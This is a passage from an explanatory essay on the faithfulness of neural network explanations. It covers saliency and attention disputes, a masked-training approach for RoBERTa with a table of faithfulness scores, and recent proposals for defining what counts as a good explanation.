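Chaszczewicz doubts that any method can explain predictions reliably without reference to a task. She finds the same pattern in research on attention, on saliency maps for images, and on explanations for networks that process graphs. Researchers introduce a method with examples from a simple setting, others devise tests that cast doubt on it, and further tests give conflicting results, so nobody can say which version to use for a given task.

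The doubts about saliency maps came from a test that trained a network on random labels. Many methods produced a similar, sensible-looking map for this useless network and for a properly trained one, and only two methods fully passed both this test and a companion check. Later work showed that the results of such checks depend on the combination of method, network and task.

The research on graphs is the most relevant to formal definitions because it began with a precise target. Researchers generated random graphs in which a planted pattern determined the correct label, then measured whether a method could find the pattern. Chaszczewicz reports the same obstacles even with this clear test, and there was still a dispute about what the test showed.

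Three case histories can't prove that a general-purpose explanation is impossible, and she does not present them as a survey. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives a stronger reason to doubt that one is possible, at least for the methods it covers, because the same attribution can be consistent with opposite answers to a user's question.

Once the task is defined, attention may be of little use for it. To find out whether a verdict depends on one word, one can delete the word and see whether the verdict changes. But an average IMDB review of 179 tokens has 15,931 pairs of tokens, and testing every larger combination is infeasible. An attention heatmap could suggest which combinations to try first. Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments have partly tested whether attention does this better than other rankings, and the results mostly favour gradients.

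### Building a model to fit the definition

Researchers usually produce an explanation first and then look for a way to measure its faithfulness. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) suggest reversing the order by designing models so that the faithfulness of their explanations is easy to measure. The explanations need not come from the models themselves.

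Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do this for RoBERTa. They acknowledge "multiple definitions of truth" for importance and choose one: if the words an explanation ranks highest are truly important, masking them should harm performance more than masking random words. Classifiers usually aren't fine-tuned on masked text, so masking may lower their performance even when the masked words are unimportant.

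They deal with this by masking tokens during training. They leave half of each batch of texts intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. On average over 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on ordinary text. When they masked every token, a normally trained classifier did worse than always guessing the most common label, which suggests it could not handle masks. The classifier trained with masking did not have this problem. A statistical test on the network's internal vectors also found that masked texts consistently resembled the training data only after training with masking.

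To measure faithfulness, they mask the top-ranked tokens a few at a time, recalculating the ranking after each step, and plot how performance falls. The score is the area between this curve and the curve for random masking, so a method that does no better than random gets 0. The table gives the scores of five of their nine methods, in per cent:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Short stories (bAbI-2) |
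|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

This is about as close as anyone has come to settling such questions by definition. The claim can be tested with little compute, and it can fail the test, as it does for gradient × input on the film reviews. The test also applies to the network people would use rather than to a retrained copy.

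The ranking of methods is less informative than it looks. Madsen and colleagues expected the method in the last row to do well because it searches directly for a high score, and leave-one-out because it masks words just as the test does. They also note that signed scores have an advantage, because masking the words a method identifies as supporting the label can push the model towards the opposite label.

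Attention was not among the nine methods. Anyone could rank words by attention in one of these models and compute the ranking's score, which would clearly show how well attention explains that model under that definition. The result would not extend to a RoBERTa trained in the usual way, which may use its input words differently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the technique also does not transfer directly to models that generate text one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a larger language model built on a similar idea.

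### Could people agree on one definition?

Recent proposals show little sign of converging on one definition. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) recommends trusting an explanation when several methods produce it. This is close to Jain and Wallace's consistency condition, which Neely and colleagues had rejected four years earlier. The paper itself mentions studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

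Other proposals leave parts of the definition for the user to specify. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, understandable to the audience and fit for the purpose. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) likewise holds that a good explanation depends on the recipient, the goal and the circumstances, and therefore calls finding one a currently ill-defined problem.

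People on both sides of the attention dispute could probably accept a definition that leaves the audience and purpose blank. A developer and a patient would fill these in differently and could reach opposite verdicts on the same heatmap without contradicting each other. That would be progress, since some of the dispute has come from people answering different questions. But people who share an audience and a purpose can still disagree about what "accurate" requires. Jain and Wiegreffe both wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions but disagreed about how to test for them.

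*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The information in an explanation must be provably correct and must contribute measurably to the understanding of someone in the target group. The attention weights of the toy review easily meet the first requirement if we present them as shares of the weighted average. Whether they meet the second depends on how readers interpret them, and a reader who concludes that "waste" carries the strongest evidence has misunderstood the model. No proof can establish what readers will conclude, so judging an explanation by this definition requires an experiment with people. About 11% of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed included such an experiment.
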